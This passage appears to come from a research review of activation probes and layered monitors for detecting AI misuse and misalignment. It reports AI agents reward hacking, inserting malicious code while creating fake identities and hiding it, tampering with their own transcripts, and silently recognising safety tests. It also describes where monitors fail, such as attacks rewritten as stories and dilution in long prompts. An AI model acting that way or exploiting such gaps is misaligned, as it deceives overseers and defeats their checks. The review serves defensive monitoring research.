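In a long enough prompt, ordinary tokens outweigh a harmful request even in an attention-pooled probe. If each of the 100 tokens in the request gets 148 times the weight of an ordinary token, the request has 94% of the total weight in a 1,000-token prompt but only 1.6% in a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking the highest score in the prompt avoids this dilution but causes false alarms on long texts. The selected probe takes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so a harmful passage is averaged only with nearby text. The team trained it only on short prompts. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

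Every monitor in the table still had trouble with attacks rewritten as stories. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, or 7,000 per million, which is far too many to block but few enough to send to a second stage.

In the team's two-stage system, the probe decides cases with very high or very low scores, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the rest, about 8% of the total. This gave fewer weighted errors than either method alone, although the error bars are wide, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as having Flash read everything. The findings informed Google's deployment of misuse probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses.

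### High stakes as a general warning

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose the broader target of detecting whether a conversation could lead to significant harm. This target covers requests for medical or investment advice as well as dangerous plans, so one probe might serve as a first filter for several risks. The team reused the model's computation but still trained the probes directly on this general concept, using conversations written by GPT-4o.

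On existing datasets about subjects such as medicine, mental health and tool use, the best probes for Llama-3.3-70B had an average AUROC above 0.91. Medium-sized language models performed comparably but used about a million times as much compute. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could work alone where false alarms affect users directly.

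The probe made some crude mistakes on handwritten examples. It flagged a question about leaving through emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It could also fail to flag text that praised "responsible money laundering".

For the second stage, the team sent the cases with probe scores closest to the median to a language model, then averaged its score with the probe's. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model did as well reading 40% of the cases this way as reading all of them. This rule made sense because half the test cases were high-stakes, so the borderline cases were near the median. When bad cases are rare, the median case is plainly harmless, and the cases to send are among the highest scores instead.

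Adding only 32 labelled examples from the intended setting noticeably improved the probes, so a developer who can find that many examples of a risk may do better to adapt an old probe than to use it unchanged.

None of these systems depends on a feature that researchers had found for another purpose. They show that reading activations is practical and takes little compute, which matters for reuse, but they don't show that a reused feature would have worked as well. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers from January 2026, also notes that the Anthropic and Google systems monitor for misuse by people and don't address misalignment of the model itself.

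### OpenAI's first layer

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to look for misalignment. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, lists the stages of its monitoring system for internal traffic:

- **Layer 0:** activation probes
- **Layer 1:** a model-based reviewer
- **Layer 2:** an investigative agent
- **Layer 3:** automated investigation
- **Human response**

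The monitors are meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates. According to *Rogue AI agents*, a post by an interpretability researcher, OpenAI's activation classifiers inspect every token the model generates and pass on worrying signals for deeper investigation.

Reused features would be most valuable here, where labelled examples are scarce. But a developer could build a first layer of probes either from directions found in earlier research or from new ones trained for the purpose.

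Goodfire's work on reward hacking shows that the training material can be simple. The company found its direction by taking the difference of means on artificial code examples. Yet the internet texts that activate it most strongly include a passage about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests and another about an image program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. The direction seems to represent something broader than bad code.

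False alarms are also less of a problem for reward hacking than for most risks, because reward hacking is so common. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. If half of all runs contain reward hacking, a monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate will produce alarms that are correct 94% of the time.

### What activations add to a monitor that reads the text

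A probe can save a lot of money even if it detects nothing that a careful reader of the text would miss. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) measures what probes add by comparing monitors that had a deception probe's score for each token with monitors that didn't. It describes the gains from existing probes as "weak but encouraging".

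The gain was clearer for weapons requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested their classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information. Combining the probe with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining two text classifiers. The scores of the probe and the text classifier were also less correlated than those of the two text classifiers. The team chose the weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the combinations' results, but weighting the probe and text classifier equally worked nearly as well.

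Anthropic takes this as evidence that the probe and the classifier each detect things the other can't. That may be true even if the activations contain nothing that is missing from the text. The probe uses activations from Claude Sonnet 4, which is larger than the models behind both text classifiers, so it may benefit from a better reading of the same words. Obeso and colleagues' hallucination probes, for instance, lost little accuracy on text that another model had written. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the exchanges to a different model of similar size and fitting a probe to that model's activations.

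A developer trying to stop jailbreaks can benefit from the combination without knowing why it works better. The reason matters a great deal for catching a model that conceals its intentions, because a better reading of the text won't help if the text contains no sign of them.

Some research on reasoning models found a larger advantage for activations. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025), a linear probe read activations from a model's written reasoning and predicted whether its final answer would be unsafe. It did significantly better than every method that read the reasoning as text, including people and highly capable language models. It also worked well before the reasoning was finished, so such a probe could stop an unsafe answer early. The same advantage may not apply to finished replies, because a text monitor can then read the answer itself.

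Results from agents are less encouraging. In Sinha's prompt-injection tests, counting words predicted whether a model would obey an attack about as well as reading the model's activations did. *Rogue AI agents* reports that probes on two open models predicted the risk level of an agent's next tool call with 90.3% and 88.5% accuracy. The features behind these predictions involved things like password changes and account permissions, and the paper acknowledges that the probes may partly be recovering evidence already in the text.

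The evidence on SAE features in this setting is also mixed. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends SAE-based probes over ordinary ones when compute is limited, and prompted probing, which gives the model a question about the risk before reading its activations, when more is available. But ordinary probes were more accurate than SAE-based ones in both the tool-call tests and the broader comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues.

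*Rogue AI agents* leaves open whether internal signals can catch failures that other monitors miss. According to the post, the same question appears in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report on how AI systems may become harder to monitor and investigate. Standard security monitoring has caught at least one alarming case without reading any activations. In one of the institute's evaluations, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, created fake identities to influence its maintainer, and then tried to hide what it had done.

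### Signals that models leave out of their text

The argument for relying more on activations is that models' written reasoning may become less informative. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI acknowledges that its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor. Goodfire reports that models involved in a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts. Such tampering could mislead a monitor that depends on those transcripts.

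Some of the most direct evidence of unwritten signals comes from natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it.
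2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction closer to the original.

People can read these descriptions directly, whereas they have to interpret an SAE's latents. Nobody has to choose a concept in advance, so a description could point to a problem that no probe exists for.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes using the method to check whether Claude models recognise safety tests without mentioning it. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, 16% of the descriptions showed signs that Claude knew it was being tested, although it never wrote this. Such signs appeared on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% for real conversations that users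 had agreed to share for training.

The difference suggests that the method doesn't just report suspicions at random. But benchmark problems differ from ordinary conversations in subject and style, so a description might mention testing because the problem looks like a typical test question. A comparison with real coding requests that closely resemble the benchmark problems would be more convincing.

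If models do recognise tests this often, they may behave differently in real use, so a monitor's results on staged scenarios may not apply there.

Anthropic also tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive. The motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Without access to the training data, an automated auditor using natural language autoencoders identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools.

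The descriptions can also be wrong. One mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Researchers can catch an error like this by checking the transcript, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Training rewards descriptions that allow a good reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee that every statement in them is true. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them with other methods.

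The method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes, so using it on all traffic would take too much compute. At 300 tokens each, describing every activation at one layer for a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million tokens. For now, the method is better suited to the last stages of review, where an investigator can apply it to a few activations from conversations already selected by monitors that use less compute.
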